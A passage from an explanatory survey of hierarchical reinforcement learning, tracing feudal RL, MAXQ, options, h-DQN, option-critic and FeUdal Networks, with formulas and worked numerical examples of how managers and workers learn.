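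Hiding the exact location from higher managers also makes the problem at their levels no longer a Markov decision process, which Dayan and Hinton call a "more serious concern". Two visits to the same quarter look identical to the top manager, but the agent may be next to an exit in one and trapped behind the barrier in the other, so the same order can have very different results. They say that this can make the problem insoluble.

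Kaelbling, Littman and Moore give a simple example of how this happens. An agent going from an office to a printer may end up in either of two hallways that look the same. It needs to go east in one and west in the other. If it always makes the same choice in a hallway, it will never get out of one of them, so on average it takes infinitely long to reach the printer. Choosing at random works better, and in their example the best policy goes east about 60% of the time. The softmax rule might likewise help a feudal manager escape such traps, though it would waste many moves.

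Dayan and Hinton proposed using smaller regions wherever the large ones hide too much detail. They thought a system by Andrew Moore and Christopher Atkeson for detecting such cases would fit well with theirs. Moore's PartiGame, as Kaelbling, Littman and Moore describe it, starts with large cells and splits them when it detects that they are too coarse to get the agent past an obstacle.

### Later criticism and proofs

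In his 1999 paper *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich compares the feudal system with MAXQ, his own method for dividing a task into subtasks. He reports that MAXQ performed better on Dayan and Hinton's maze task, but gives no figures. He also objects that the feudal algorithm suits only a particular kind of problem and doesn't converge to any well-defined optimal policy.

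Dietterich attributes MAXQ's advantage to the fact that each feudal manager uses only the Q-values at its own level. Suppose two routes each require two moves between blocks, but one takes four steps and the other takes twelve because it goes around the barrier. A manager that counts only moves between blocks rates the routes equally. MAXQ can distinguish them because it adds the lower levels' estimated costs to the manager's own estimate. Dayan and Hinton had recognised that managers need some measure of the actual cost of their orders, but in the maze they updated each level according to the path length at that level.

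In *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Dietterich makes a related criticism of information hiding. He calls the feudal system's simplification of the state "unsafe" because it gives each learner only a partial view of the problem and rules out formal guarantees. Leaving out information can be harmless if it doesn't affect the choice. In his example of a taxi collecting a passenger, the destination doesn't matter until the passenger is on board. In Dayan and Hinton's maze, however, the agent's exact square matters to the top manager's choice because it affects how long an order will take and whether it is a good idea.

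Researchers have since proved that some feudal systems converge, but under conditions that avoid this difficulty. In 2023, Carvalho and colleagues showed that a manager's Q-learning converges if the worker's policy does, even though the manager's problem keeps changing while the worker learns. Their result extends to any number of levels. They assumed that the manager sees the full state and that the worker acts for a random number of steps before the manager chooses again.

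Manenti and Iannelli (2025), in *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, went further by allowing each level's problem to depend on what the other is learning. They analysed a two-level system in which the manager and worker learn at different rates, and proved that under certain conditions both sets of Q-values converge to an equilibrium in which each level's policy is the best response to the other's. These policies may not be the best for the original task, because the worker may be optimising a different reward.

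This proof also assumes that the manager sees the full state. Dayan and Hinton's top manager sees only which of four quarters the agent is in, so neither proof covers the 1992 system. There is now a good theoretical case for having a manager set goals for a worker, but still not for the coarse view that made Dayan and Hinton's top manager so quick to train.

### An attempt on another gridworld

Stephen Robertson, a student at Rhodes University in South Africa, tried to apply the method to a more complicated problem. *Using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning to Balance Conflicting Sub-Problems* (Robertson, 2005) describes a task with no end point, in which a creature in a 6 × 6 gridworld has to eat, drink, avoid a hazard and rest in a shelter. The shelter decays, and the creature has to collect wood to repair it. Seven variables describe the state: two for the creature's position, one each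 for nourishment, hydration, health and the condition of the shelter, and one for whether the creature is carrying wood.

Robertson followed Dayan and Hinton in dividing each variable in half. This gives four regions with two variables, but 2⁷ = 128 with seven. More levels would have taken too much memory, so he used one manager above a single layer of sub-managers.

Defining the commands was a bigger problem. In the maze, the agent moves in one direction at a time, so four compass commands cover every move to a neighbouring region. In Robertson's gridworld, several variables can change at once; for example, the creature might satisfy its hunger in the same step that its shelter deteriorates. Robertson therefore let the manager name any of the 128 regions as the destination, although many could not be reached directly.

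A flat agent's table had 225,000 entries. The feudal system's lower level had about 28.8 million, because it needed a separate set of entries for each of 128 possible orders. Some entries would never be used because they belonged to impossible orders, but the system had to discover which ones. In Dayan and Hinton's maze, the lowest level also had to obey every order, but its table was only five times as large as the flat agent's.

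The feudal system performed badly. Its average reward never rose above 50, while the flat agent learned a sensible routine of eating, drinking and returning to the shelter to rest. The feudal agent also did much worse on a simplified version of the task that gave high rewards for keeping nourishment and hydration high. Changing the time-out from 5 steps to 50 made little difference. Robertson blamed the large number of high-level actions and concluded that the method applies directly only where such actions are clearly defined.

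Robertson's student thesis ran a handful of trials and tested his adaptation rather than the original algorithm. Because the task never ended, he had to invent a new way to reward the manager, based on the average reward per step that the agent had previously collected in each region. He warned that this untested method "could fail horribly". The poor results might come from the manager's learning rule, the huge number of commands or the use of only two levels, and his experiments don't separate these causes.

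The thesis is still useful because it illustrates Dayan and Hinton's warning that the method needs a natural division of the state space. A maze has an almost ready-made division, because nearby squares belong together and a few directions describe every move between regions. Splitting the ranges of a creature's hunger, health and position in half all at once produces regions with no such structure, and learning to obey takes more training with every command that the manager might give.

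## Given subgoals and learned options, 1993 to 2016

Designers supplied the regions and commands for Dayan and Hinton's maze agent. Over the next two decades, they still had to supply part of the hierarchy for most hierarchical agents, such as places to reach, a partial program or a list of subtasks. Researchers began using deep neural networks in hierarchical agents in 2016. One of the first deep systems took its subgoals from a hand-built object detector, and another used no subgoals.

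### Landmarks, partial programs and task graphs

In *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, Kaelbling (1993) gave the agent a map of landmarks. The agent moved on a 10 × 10 grid and knew where the goal was, but the goal moved to a random square each time the agent reached it. The designer chose 12 squares as landmarks, assigned every square to a nearby landmark and listed which landmarks were neighbours.

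The agent learns D(s, a, g), the expected number of steps to destination *g* if it starts with action *a* in square *s*:

D(s, a, g) ← D(s, a, g) + η [ 1 + min D(s′, a′, g) − D(s, a, g) ]

This is the same path-length update as in the feudal maze, with a destination in place of a manager's command. If the goal is in the agent's own region, the agent heads straight for it. Otherwise, it finds the shortest chain of landmarks to the goal's region and heads for the next landmark in the chain. It rarely reaches a landmark, because it picks a new target as soon as it enters another region.

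Each move the agent makes is evidence about the distance to many destinations, not only the one it was heading for, so Kaelbling updated the estimates for all the squares in the region and all the neighbouring landmarks every time. The landmarks also save memory. Dietterich counted 6,070 entries for the landmark method on this grid, compared with 40,000 for a table of distances from every square to every other.

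The landmark method learned faster at first than the method that learned all the distances, and it ran more than three times as fast. But it reached fewer goals in the long run, partly because its routes had to follow the landmarks. Randomly generated landmark networks gave similar results, so the designer didn't have to choose the landmarks carefully, at least on this open grid.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines*, Parr and Russell instead had the designer write a program that leaves some choices open. Their maze has about 3,600 states and corridors full of obstacles. The top level of the program chooses a corridor at each intersection. The middle level chooses between backing away from an obstacle and following its wall, with two versions of each, and the bottom level carries out the chosen manoeuvre. The program fixes everything except these choices, and the agent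 learns Q-values only at the choice points, from the environment reward, without subgoals or intrinsic reward.

This agent needed 270,000 iterations to reach a level of performance that ordinary Q-learning reached after 9,000,000. Parr and Russell also proved that the agent converges to the best policy the program allows. They acknowledge that the speed-up reflects the knowledge they wrote into the program.

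In Dietterich's MAXQ, the designer supplies a graph of subtasks and specifies when each one ends, which smaller subtasks or primitive actions it can use, and how desirable each of its end states is. The agent learns how to carry out each subtask. Dietterich's main example is a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid, which has to collect a passenger from one of four locations and deliver them to another. The agent receives a reward of −1 for every action and 20 for a delivery. The whole task, Root, uses the subtasks Get and Put, which both use Navigate, so the agent has to learn only once how to drive to each location.

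MAXQ splits the value of choosing subtask *a* within task *i* into two parts:

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

V is the reward the agent expects to collect while it carries out *a*, and C is the reward it expects from then until *i* ends. Suppose the taxi is three squares from the passenger, whose destination is five squares further on. Get takes three moves and a pick-up, so V is −4. The rest of the job takes five moves and a put-down and earns 20, so C is −6 + 20 = 14. The value of choosing Get is therefore −4 + 14 = 10.

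The split lets the agent ignore irrelevant detail, such as the passenger's destination when it learns V for Get. Get always ends at the passenger's location, so C doesn't depend on where the taxi started, and the agent needs only one value of C for each pair of pick-up point and destination.

Dietterich tested how much this matters on a version of the task with unreliable steering and a passenger who sometimes changes destination. MAXQ started better than flat Q-learning because the task graph ruled out pointless actions, such as trying to put down a passenger who wasn't in the taxi. But when each subtask had to learn separate values for every full state, MAXQ took longer to converge than the flat agent. When the subtasks ignored irrelevant detail, MAXQ reached the best policy its hierarchy allowed after about 40,000 steps, roughly half as many as the flat agent needed to do equally well.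 On Kaelbling's grid, MAXQ was also much slower than flat Q-learning when its subtasks used the full state, and about three times as fast when they ignored irrelevant detail.

This is one of the few early experiments to separate the parts of a hierarchy. On these tasks, the hierarchy learned faster overall only when each part of the agent had less to learn; long actions and subtasks alone weren't enough. On the taxi task, the flat agent still did better in the end, because the hierarchy was slow to react when the passenger changed destination. Dietterich removed this disadvantage by gradually letting the agent reconsider its choice of subtask after every step.

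### Options

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, looked for the smallest extension of reinforcement learning that would give a general treatment of actions lasting many steps. They called such an action an option, and it has three parts:

- The initiation set, I, contains the states in which the agent can start the option.
- The policy, π, chooses the actions while the option is running.
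- The termination rule, β(s), gives the probability that the option stops when the agent arrives in state *s*.

An option for opening a door, for instance, could start in any state where there is a door. Its policy would reach for the handle and turn it, and its termination rule would stop it once the door was open. A primitive action is an option that always stops after one step, so an agent can choose between long and short actions in the same way.

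A higher policy picks an option, waits for it to stop and then picks another. Because options take different amounts of time, this is no longer an ordinary Markov decision process but a semi-Markov one. The Q-learning update needs only a small change. If option *o* starts in state *s*, runs for *k* steps and stops in state *s′*, the agent updates

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + η [ r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o) ]

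where *r* is now the discounted reward from the whole run:

r = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁

With k = 1, this is the ordinary update. Suppose γ = 0.9, η = 1 and an option takes five unrewarded steps to a doorway where the best entry is 1. The new entry is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and a single update has carried the value back five squares instead of one.

The exponent also gives the agent a reason to prefer the quicker of two options that end in the same place. Dayan and Hinton's managers had no such reason.

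Sutton and colleagues tested options in a gridworld with four rooms joined by doorways. The agent receives a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere, and a third of its moves go in the wrong direction. Each room has two ready-made options, one for each doorway, which follow the shortest path there. Agents with these options reached the goal much sooner than agents using ordinary Q-learning, even in the first episode. They had not yet experienced the reward when they first reached the goal, so the initial advantage must have come from exploration.

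When the goal was in the middle of a room, an agent that could only use the doorway options did worst in the long run. None of these options stops at such a goal, so the agent could only reach it by chance while travelling between doorways. Letting the agent take single steps as well solved this. The experiment's setup favoured hierarchy, because the designers supplied options that worked perfectly and suited the layout. Klissarov and colleagues cite a 2008 study as evidence that a badly matched hierarchy can make exploration much worse.

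The agent can also interrupt an option before it finishes and switch if choosing afresh is worth more than continuing. Sutton and colleagues proved that this never makes the policy worse. The agent can also learn about options it isn't using. If several options could have produced the same move north, the agent can update the values of all of them from that move. In one experiment, an agent that only made random single moves learned the values of the doorway options without ever selecting one.

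### How options differ from feudal managers

A feudal manager passes down a command. A policy over options, like Singh's gating module, only chooses which worker acts.

The number of workers also differs. In the standard options framework, each option has a separate policy, so eight options need eight workers. Each of Dayan and Hinton's block managers is a single worker that learns to obey five commands. The two arrangements are mathematically close, because a worker with its command held fixed behaves like an option. It starts in its region, follows one policy and stops when it leaves that region.

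The options framework has no reward-hiding rule. The higher policy always learns from environment reward, while the options may be fixed in advance. Sutton and colleagues also describe how to train an option towards a subgoal by adding a bonus that depends on the state where it stops. The option's return still includes the environment reward it collects on the way, so it can learn to avoid low-reward routes that a purely feudal worker would have no reason to avoid.

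Options don't require information hiding either. The higher policy has access to the full state, which makes it possible to prove that Q-learning converges to the best values achievable with a fixed set of options. But the higher policy no longer has the small table that made Dayan and Hinton's top manager quick to train. Sutton and colleagues also assumed that the subgoals were given, and left open how to choose them.

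### Finding subgoals by clustering

Bakker and Schmidhuber (2004) addressed that question with an algorithm called HASSLE. It groups similar raw observations into clusters, which become the subgoals, so the designer no longer has to draw the regions by hand. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* explains that the manager uses the current cluster as its coarse view of the state and chooses another cluster as the subgoal.

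HASSLE has several workers, and each comes to specialise in particular subgoals. In an office-navigation task, one worker learned only to leave rooms and another only to move along corridors. The manager's values cover the whole environment coarsely, while each worker's values cover a small part of it in detail.

Bakker and Schmidhuber reported that HASSLE outperformed several flat methods. Dayan and Hinton had considered the most serious problem to be that different situations can look the same to a manager with a coarse view. To address this, Bakker and Schmidhuber ran a second experiment in which the manager had a memory of earlier observations, which it could use to tell such situations apart.

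If each of *n* clusters is a possible command, the manager may have to learn *n* × *n* values, and many of the commands will be impossible to carry out directly. Robertson had a similar difficulty when he let a feudal manager name any of 128 regions. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* describes a successor to HASSLE, called HABS, in which the manager chooses among workers instead of clusters. The workers organise themselves around the behaviours the task needs, and the number of commands no longer depends on the number of clusters.

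### One network for many goals

When each subgoal has its own worker, one worker can't easily use what another has learned. Kaelbling's table avoided separate workers by making the destination an extra index, but the agent still had to learn every entry from experience. In 2015, Tom Schaul and colleagues introduced universal value function approximators, which replace such a table with a neural network. The network takes a state and a goal and estimates V(s, g), the value of the state to an agent trying to reach that goal.

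The same idea works for Q-values. For goal *g*, the network's estimate of Q(s, a, g) moves towards

r_g + γ max Q(s′, a′, g)

where r_g is the reward for reaching *g*. If the agent has reached the goal, the second term drops out. Everything else is ordinary Q-learning, except that all the goals share one set of weights.

The network can generalise across goals as well as states, so it might give sensible values for a square that the agent has never practised reaching. This makes it practical to train a single worker for a large set of subgoals, from which a manager can choose. However, the network may generalise incorrectly, and somebody still has to decide how to represent a goal.

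### Two Q-networks and a list of objects

*Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2016) combined a goal-conditioned worker with deep Q-learning. Deep Q-networks (DQN) had learned to play many Atari games from the screen, but they did badly where reward was sparse. Its system, h-DQN, has one Q-network for the manager and another for the worker.

The manager estimates Q₂(s, g), the value of choosing subgoal *g* in state *s*. The worker estimates Q₁(s, a, g), the value of action *a* when it is trying to reach *g*. The worker acts until it reaches the subgoal or the episode ends. If the episode is still running, the manager then chooses again. The two networks learn from different rewards:

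- At every step, the worker's estimate moves towards r + γ max Q₁(s′, a′, g), where *r* is an intrinsic reward for reaching the subgoal.
- When the worker stops, the manager's estimate moves towards F + γ max Q₂(s′, g′), where F is the total environment reward collected since the manager's last choice.

Each network has its own replay memory. If the worker spends k steps on a subgoal, the manager's formula applies the discount γ only once, whereas Sutton and colleagues' update would apply γᵏ. This weakens the manager's preference for subgoals that the worker can reach quickly.

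This is reward hiding in Dayan and Hinton's sense, because the worker never learns from the environment reward. But the design doesn't use information hiding, since both networks receive the same four recent frames of the game. The worker also receives an image marking the location of its subgoal.

Kulkarni and colleagues first tested the method without neural networks, on a chain of six states. The agent starts in the second state, and the episode ends when it reaches the first. It earns 1 if it has visited the sixth state by then and 0.01 otherwise. A move right succeeds half the time and otherwise takes the agent left. Flat Q-learning learned to go straight to the first state, earning 0.01. The hierarchical agent, which could choose any state as a subgoal, averaged about 0.13 over ten runs.

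A flat policy could have done better than either. An agent that always tries to go right reaches the sixth state before the first in one attempt out of five, so it would average about 0.21. The flat learner failed to find this policy or to value it correctly. This is harder because the current state doesn't record whether the agent has already visited the sixth.

The main test was the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. In the first room, the player has to climb down ladders, avoid a skull and reach a key, which earns 100 points. Opening a door with the key earns another 300. An agent that presses buttons at random rarely reaches the key.

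Kulkarni and colleagues built an object detector to supply subgoals, including the key, two doors and three ladders. The worker earned an intrinsic reward when the player's character reached the chosen object. Training had two stages:

1. For about 2.3 million steps, the manager chose subgoals at random while the worker learned to reach them. Jameson had prepared his pole-balancing worker for its manager in the same way.
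2. For about 2 million more steps, the manager and worker learned together. The worker explored less for each subgoal as its success rate rose.

The agent first learned to reach easier objects, such as the middle ladder, and then the key. By the end of training it earned around 400 points per episode, enough for the key and one door. A flat DQN scored 0, and the best earlier deep system that Kulkarni and colleagues cite averaged 4.16.

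The result is strong evidence that intrinsic rewards for reaching useful objects can help an agent reach a sparse reward. It is weaker evidence that the two levels helped, because the flat DQN had no object detector and no reward for reaching a ladder or the key. Kulkarni and colleagues didn't test a flat agent with those advantages, and later flat agents learned to score in the game by other means. They acknowledged that solving the whole game would require the agent to discover objects automatically, remember more and sometimes abandon a subgoal partway through. FeUdal Networks, published the following year, replaced the hand-picked objects with subgoals that the manager learned.

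### Learning options from environment reward

In *The Option-Critic Architecture*, Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016) tried to do without subgoals. They argued that finding good subgoals is hard to scale up and that learning to reach them can take as much work as solving the whole task. In their system, the designer chooses only the number of options. The agent learns the options' policies, their termination rules and the policy that chooses between them, all from the environment reward.

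Each option's policy learns by policy gradient to maximise the return over the rest of the task, including reward collected after the option stops and others take over. This is the opposite of reward hiding, because every part of the hierarchy learns from the reward for the overall task.

The termination rule also learns by gradient. If ϑ stands for its parameters, the update after the agent arrives in state *s′* with option *o* running is

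ϑ ← ϑ − η [ Q(s′, o) − V(s′) ] ∂β(s′)/∂ϑ

Here V(s′) is the expected value of choosing an option afresh. Suppose continuing is worth 0.7 and choosing afresh is worth 0.8. The bracket is then −0.1, so the update makes the option more likely to stop there. If continuing is worth more, the update makes the option last longer. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) draws on the same rule for a network that switches between specialised parts.

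In the four-room gridworld, option-critic initially learned about as fast as flat agents. As in Dayan and Hinton's maze, the clearest benefit came when the task changed. Bacon and colleagues moved the goal after 1,000 episodes, and option-critic recovered faster than two flat methods, on average over 350 runs. Its options also tended to stop near doorways, although the researchers had not specified that doorways were useful.

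With eight options and a deep network, option-critic beat the original DQN's results on three of four Atari games. In a version of *Seaquest* with only two options, one specialised in moving up and the other in moving down. None of the four games was *Montezuma's Revenge*, and option-critic has no obvious way to learn when the agent never finds a reward. If every reward so far and all the estimated values are zero, neither gradient gives the options anything to learn. An h-DQN worker can still learn to reach a subgoal, such as a ladder, before the agent finds any reward in the game.

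Even with plenty of reward, the hierarchy can degenerate when one option learns to do everything. Each option's policy takes the full state as input and can be started in any state, so any one of them can represent the best policy for the whole task. The objective doesn't reward using the others, and an option that performs better early on will be chosen more often, receive more training and improve further.

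Options can also shrink until the agent switches at every step. Bacon and colleagues observed this tendency and expected it, since primitive actions are enough to solve any Markov decision process. If the agent always picks the best option when it chooses afresh, V(s′) is the value of the best option, and continuing the current option can never be worth more. The bracket in the termination update is then zero or negative, so the update can shorten an option but never lengthen it. Small errors in the estimated values are enough to start the shrinking.

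To counter it, Bacon and colleagues added a margin of 0.01 to the bracket. Suppose the current option is worth 0.795 and the best one 0.8. The margin raises the bracket from −0.005 to +0.005, so the option becomes more likely to continue instead of more likely to stop. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) describes a related remedy, a "deliberation cost", which sets how much better another option must be before the agent should switch to it.

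This margin addresses only one of the two problems, and the designer has to choose its size. The options still shrink if it is too small, and if it is too large, the first option the agent picks may run for the whole episode, which again leaves one option doing everything.

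## How FeUdal Networks work, 2017

The h-DQN agent depended on subgoals that its designers supplied. Option-critic used no subgoals, but its options tended to collapse. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, by Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues at DeepMind (2017), introduced FuN, an agent whose manager learns to set explicit subgoals for a worker. Each subgoal is a direction in a latent space, the internal vector space in which a network represents observations. The worker earns an intrinsic reward for moving the latent state in that direction.

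### From an image to an action

Vezhnevets and colleagues designed FuN for video games and 3D mazes, where each observation is an image. At every step, the agent turns the image into action probabilities as follows:

1. A perception network, which both levels share, turns the image into a vector *z* of 256 numbers. It has two convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, and one fully connected layer.
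2. The manager passes *z* through another layer to get its latent state, *s*.
3. The manager's recurrent network combines *s* with its memory of earlier steps and puts out a vector, which it rescales to length 1. This is the goal, *g*, a direction in the same space as *s*.
4. The agent adds the current goal to those from the previous *c* steps, where *c* is the goal horizon, set to 10. It multiplies the sum by a learned matrix Φ to get a much shorter vector, *w*, with 16 entries.
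5. The worker's recurrent network combines *z* with its own memory and puts out a matrix U, which has a row of 16 numbers for each action.
6. The agent multiplies U by *w* to get a score for each action, and the softmax rule turns the scores into probabilities.

The last three steps amount to

w = Φ [ g(t − c) + … + g(t) ]

π = softmax(U w)

Suppose *w* had only two entries and the game had three actions, with the rows (−1, 0) for left, (1, 0) for right and (0, 1) for jump. If *w* = (2, 0), the scores are −2, 2 and 0, and the worker goes right with probability 0.87. If *w* = (0, 2), it jumps with probability 0.79. The worker's recurrent network produces these rows without receiving the current goal as an input, and the goal then determines which action is most likely.

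The multiplication by Φ has no bias term, a constant that a network layer adds regardless of its input. With a bias, training could shrink Φ to zero and leave *w* at the same value at every step. The worker could then choose its actions without using the goals, much as one of Jameson's workers learned to ignore its manager. Without a bias, shrinking Φ to zero also makes *w* zero, so every action scores zero and the worker moves at random. The worker therefore has to use the goals to prefer one action over another.

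Omitting the bias doesn't guarantee that the goals carry useful information. If the manager produced nearly the same goal at every step, *w* would still be nearly constant.

The manager produces a new goal at every step, but the worker's instructions come from the sum of recent goals, so they change gradually. With a small probability, the agent replaces the manager's new goal with a random one to encourage exploration.

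In the Atari experiments, the agent repeats each action for four frames, so a horizon of ten steps covers only 40 frames, or about two-thirds of a second of play. The manager therefore has to reach a distant reward through a long series of short-term goals.

### How the manager learns

The manager learns which directions tend to lead to reward. Once *c* steps have passed, the agent knows how the latent state actually changed, Δs = s(t + c) − s(t), and can compare this change with the goal. The measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

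cos(Δs, g) = (Δs · g) / (|Δs| |g|)

The cosine is 1 if the two directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. If θ stands for the manager's weights, the update is

θ ← θ + η A ∂cos(Δs, g)/∂θ

Here A is the manager's advantage, which is the environment return that followed minus the return the manager had predicted. The update turns the goal towards the direction the agent moved if the return was higher than predicted, and away from it if the return was lower.

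Take a latent space with two dimensions. The goal was (1, 0), but the latent state moved by (3, 4). This movement has length 5, so its direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the cosine is 3/5 = 0.6. The cosine rises fastest if the goal changes in proportion to

(0.6, 0.8) − 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8)

With an advantage of 1 and a step size of 0.5, the goal becomes (1, 0.4), which rescales to (0.93, 0.37). The cosine is now 0.85, and further such updates would bring the goal closer to (0.6, 0.8). With an advantage of −1, the goal would have become (0.93, −0.37), with a cosine of 0.26. In the real agent, the update changes the manager's weights rather than the goal directly, so it also affects the goals for similar states.

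The worker in this example didn't follow the manager's goal, but the manager still learned from the result. In the 1992 maze, a manager learned nothing when its sub-manager disobeyed. When an accidental move turns out well, FuN's manager treats it as a better goal for next time. This resembles Dayan and Hinton's untested suggestion of using observed changes of state as goals.

The size of the update's gradient with respect to the goal is the sine of the angle between the goal and the worker's movement. The manager therefore learns from the worker's deviations. If the worker moves exactly in the goal's direction, the gradient is zero and the manager learns nothing, even if the result was terrible. This should rarely matter, because a worker that chooses its actions partly at random will almost never match a direction exactly in a space with many dimensions.

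Because the manager's own network computes the latent states, training could raise the cosine by changing how the network represents the agent's movement instead of improving the goal. To prevent this, the update treats Δs as fixed. Schmidhuber had frozen his evaluator's weights for much the same reason.

The latent space still changes during training, because the manager computes its goals from *s*. However, the update does not ensure that the space represents everything the manager's goals might need to specify. Murphy notes that FuN's learned subgoal space does not guarantee optimal behaviour.

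### How the worker learns

The worker's intrinsic reward uses the same cosine, but looks backwards. At each step it compares recent goals with what has happened since the manager set them:

r_I(t) = (1/c) Σ cos( s(t) − s(t − i), g(t − i) )

The sum runs from i = 1 to i = c. Suppose that *c* is 2, the latent state goes from (0, 0) to (3, 0) to (3, 4), and the manager sets the goal (1, 0) at the first state and (0, 1) at the second. The movement since the first goal is (3, 4), and its cosine with that goal is 0.6. The movement since the second goal is (0, 4), and its cosine with that goal is 1. The worker's reward is the average, 0.8.

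The worker gets this feedback at every step, even when rewards from the environment are rare. It depends only on the direction of movement, so a small movement gets the same reward as a large one in the same direction.

Under strict reward hiding, this would be the worker's only reward. Vezhnevets and colleagues took what they call a softer approach and trained the worker to maximise

R + α R_I

where R is the environment return, R_I is the intrinsic return and α sets how much obedience counts. Suppose a worker can obey a bad goal and collect an intrinsic return of 2 but no environment reward, or disobey it and collect an environment return of 1 but no intrinsic reward. With α = 0.4, obeying is worth 0.8 and disobeying is worth 1, so the worker learns to disobey. With α = 0.8, obeying is worth 1.6 and the worker follows the bad goal. In their experiments, α varied between 0 and 1.

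The softer rule lets the worker correct its manager's mistakes, which a worker in the 1992 maze could not do. But it weakens the separation that let Dayan and Hinton blame a bad command entirely on the manager. Designers still use this compromise. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air-Ground Delivery in Urban System* (2026), the manager indicates whether a drone or a ground carrier should deliver an order, and the worker picks the vehicle. The worker's reward combines the environment reward with a bonus or penalty for following the manager's choice.

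The worker learns by an ordinary policy gradient method, with its own value estimate covering both kinds of reward. Its discount factor can differ from the manager's. For the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, Vezhnevets and colleagues used 0.99 for the worker and 0.999 for the manager. A reward of 1 that is 500 steps away is worth 0.007 to the worker and 0.61 to the manager, so a distant environment reward influences the manager much more than the worker, even though both receive it.

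It is less clear how this design helps an agent find its first reward. Until then, every return is zero. Once the manager learns to predict zero, its advantage is also zero, so it has no basis for preferring one direction to another. The worker can still practise following goals, but they are arbitrary directions in a latent space that environment reward hasn't yet shaped. Klissarov and colleagues warn that in feudal methods a manager with too little reward to learn from may set goals that don't help the worker improve. In *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Nachum, Lee and colleagues set goals in terms of raw observations, such as a robot's position, partly to give the worker a useful learning signal from the start.

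### The transition policy gradient

Vezhnevets and colleagues justify turning the goal towards wherever the agent happened to go as a form of policy gradient, which they call the transition policy gradient.

An ordinary policy gradient would treat the goal as the manager's action. The manager would sample random variations on its preferred goal and make the ones followed by high returns more likely. But the return also depends on the worker's actions over the next *c* steps, which makes the learning signal noisy.

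Suppose instead that we ignore the worker's individual actions and look only at where the agent ends up. If the manager sets goal *g* in state *s*, there is some probability p(s′ | s, g) that the agent will be in state *s′* after *c* steps. The manager and worker together therefore act like a single policy that picks end states rather than button presses. The standard policy gradient formula applies to this policy as well, and gives an update in the direction of the average of

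A ∂log p(s′ | s, g)/∂θ

To use this formula, the agent needs an expression for *p*. FuN assumes that the direction of movement follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution centred on the goal. This distribution is similar to a bell curve, but for directions. Movement straight along the goal is the most likely, and the probability falls off equally on all sides:

p(s′ | s, g) ∝ exp( cos(s′ − s, g) )

The logarithm of the right-hand side is the cosine. The constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1 is the same for every goal direction, so its gradient is zero. This leaves the advantage times the gradient of the cosine, which is the manager's update.

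In the two-dimensional example, the assumption makes the worker's actual direction exp(0.6 − 1) = 0.67 times as likely as the one the manager asked for. Even the opposite direction is exp(−2) = 0.14 times as likely, so the worker is assumed to follow the manager only loosely. Multiplying the cosine by a constant greater than 1 would make the assumption stricter, but it would only change the size of the update, which the step size already controls.

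The assumption is wrong at first because an untrained worker doesn't follow the goals it is given. It should become more accurate with training because the worker's intrinsic reward encourages movements with a high cosine similarity to those goals. Relying on this statistical assumption lets the manager avoid the noise in individual runs, a tradeoff that *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also describes.

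But even a well-trained worker may not fit the assumption. If a wall blocks the requested direction, the agent's movements won't spread evenly around the goal. Environment reward can also lead the worker to deviate consistently to one side. The derivation further assumes that each goal lasts *c* steps, while the real worker follows a sum of goals that changes at every step. Vezhnevets and colleagues call the method approximate, and the argument is best read as a reason to expect the update to work, which experiments must then test.

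### Why no gradient passes from worker to manager

Every part of FuN is differentiable, so the whole agent could be trained as one network, with gradients from the worker's actions passing back through *w* to the goals and from there into the manager. Vezhnevets and colleagues decided against this because the goals would become internal variables like any others, and nothing would make a goal correspond to a direction in which the agent should move. In FuN, the gradients from the worker's actions train Φ but stop before they reach the manager's goals.

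Separating the manager from the worker complicates credit assignment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that they have to assign credit between levels as well as across time. If the result is bad, either the manager chose a poor goal or the worker failed to carry out a good one. Kreidieh, Berseth and colleagues (2019) argue in *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* that cutting the gradient makes this harder, because the manager gets no direct feedback on which goals the worker can achieve. The worker also has to keep up with goals that change as the manager experiments.

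Their solution was to add the worker's expected intrinsic return, with a small weight, to the manager's objective:

manager's objective = environment return + λ × worker's intrinsic return

The gradient of the added term passes from the worker through the goal to the manager, so the manager learns to prefer goals the worker can reach. Kreidieh and colleagues used λ values between 0.005 and 0.02 and reported better results than existing methods on several long tasks.

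This contradicts the original argument less than it may seem to, because FuN's worker still earns its reward for reaching goals, which keeps the goals meaningful. Vezhnevets and colleagues described the danger that goals lose their meaning when the manager is trained only through the worker's actions, with no reward that defines what a goal is. FuN's manager also gets some indirect information about what is achievable, since a positive advantage turns its goals towards changes that the worker has produced.

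### A manager with a slow memory

Both levels need memory, because a single image often doesn't show everything that matters. The worker uses a standard LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that updates its internal state at every step. For the manager, Vezhnevets and colleagues designed a variant called a dilated LSTM.

The dilated LSTM divides its internal state into r = 10 groups and updates them in rotation, one per step. At step 23, for example, it updates group 3 using the current latent state and the state group 3 stored at step 13. All ten groups use the same weights, and the network pools its outputs over the last *c* steps, so every group contributes to the result.

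Each group updates only 40 times in 400 steps, so it can preserve information for longer. This also makes training easier, because the network learns what to store by passing gradients back through its earlier updates, which becomes difficult over long sequences. FuN trains on stretches of 400 steps, but the gradient within each group passes through only 40 updates. The main baseline, an LSTM agent, normally trained on stretches of 40 steps.

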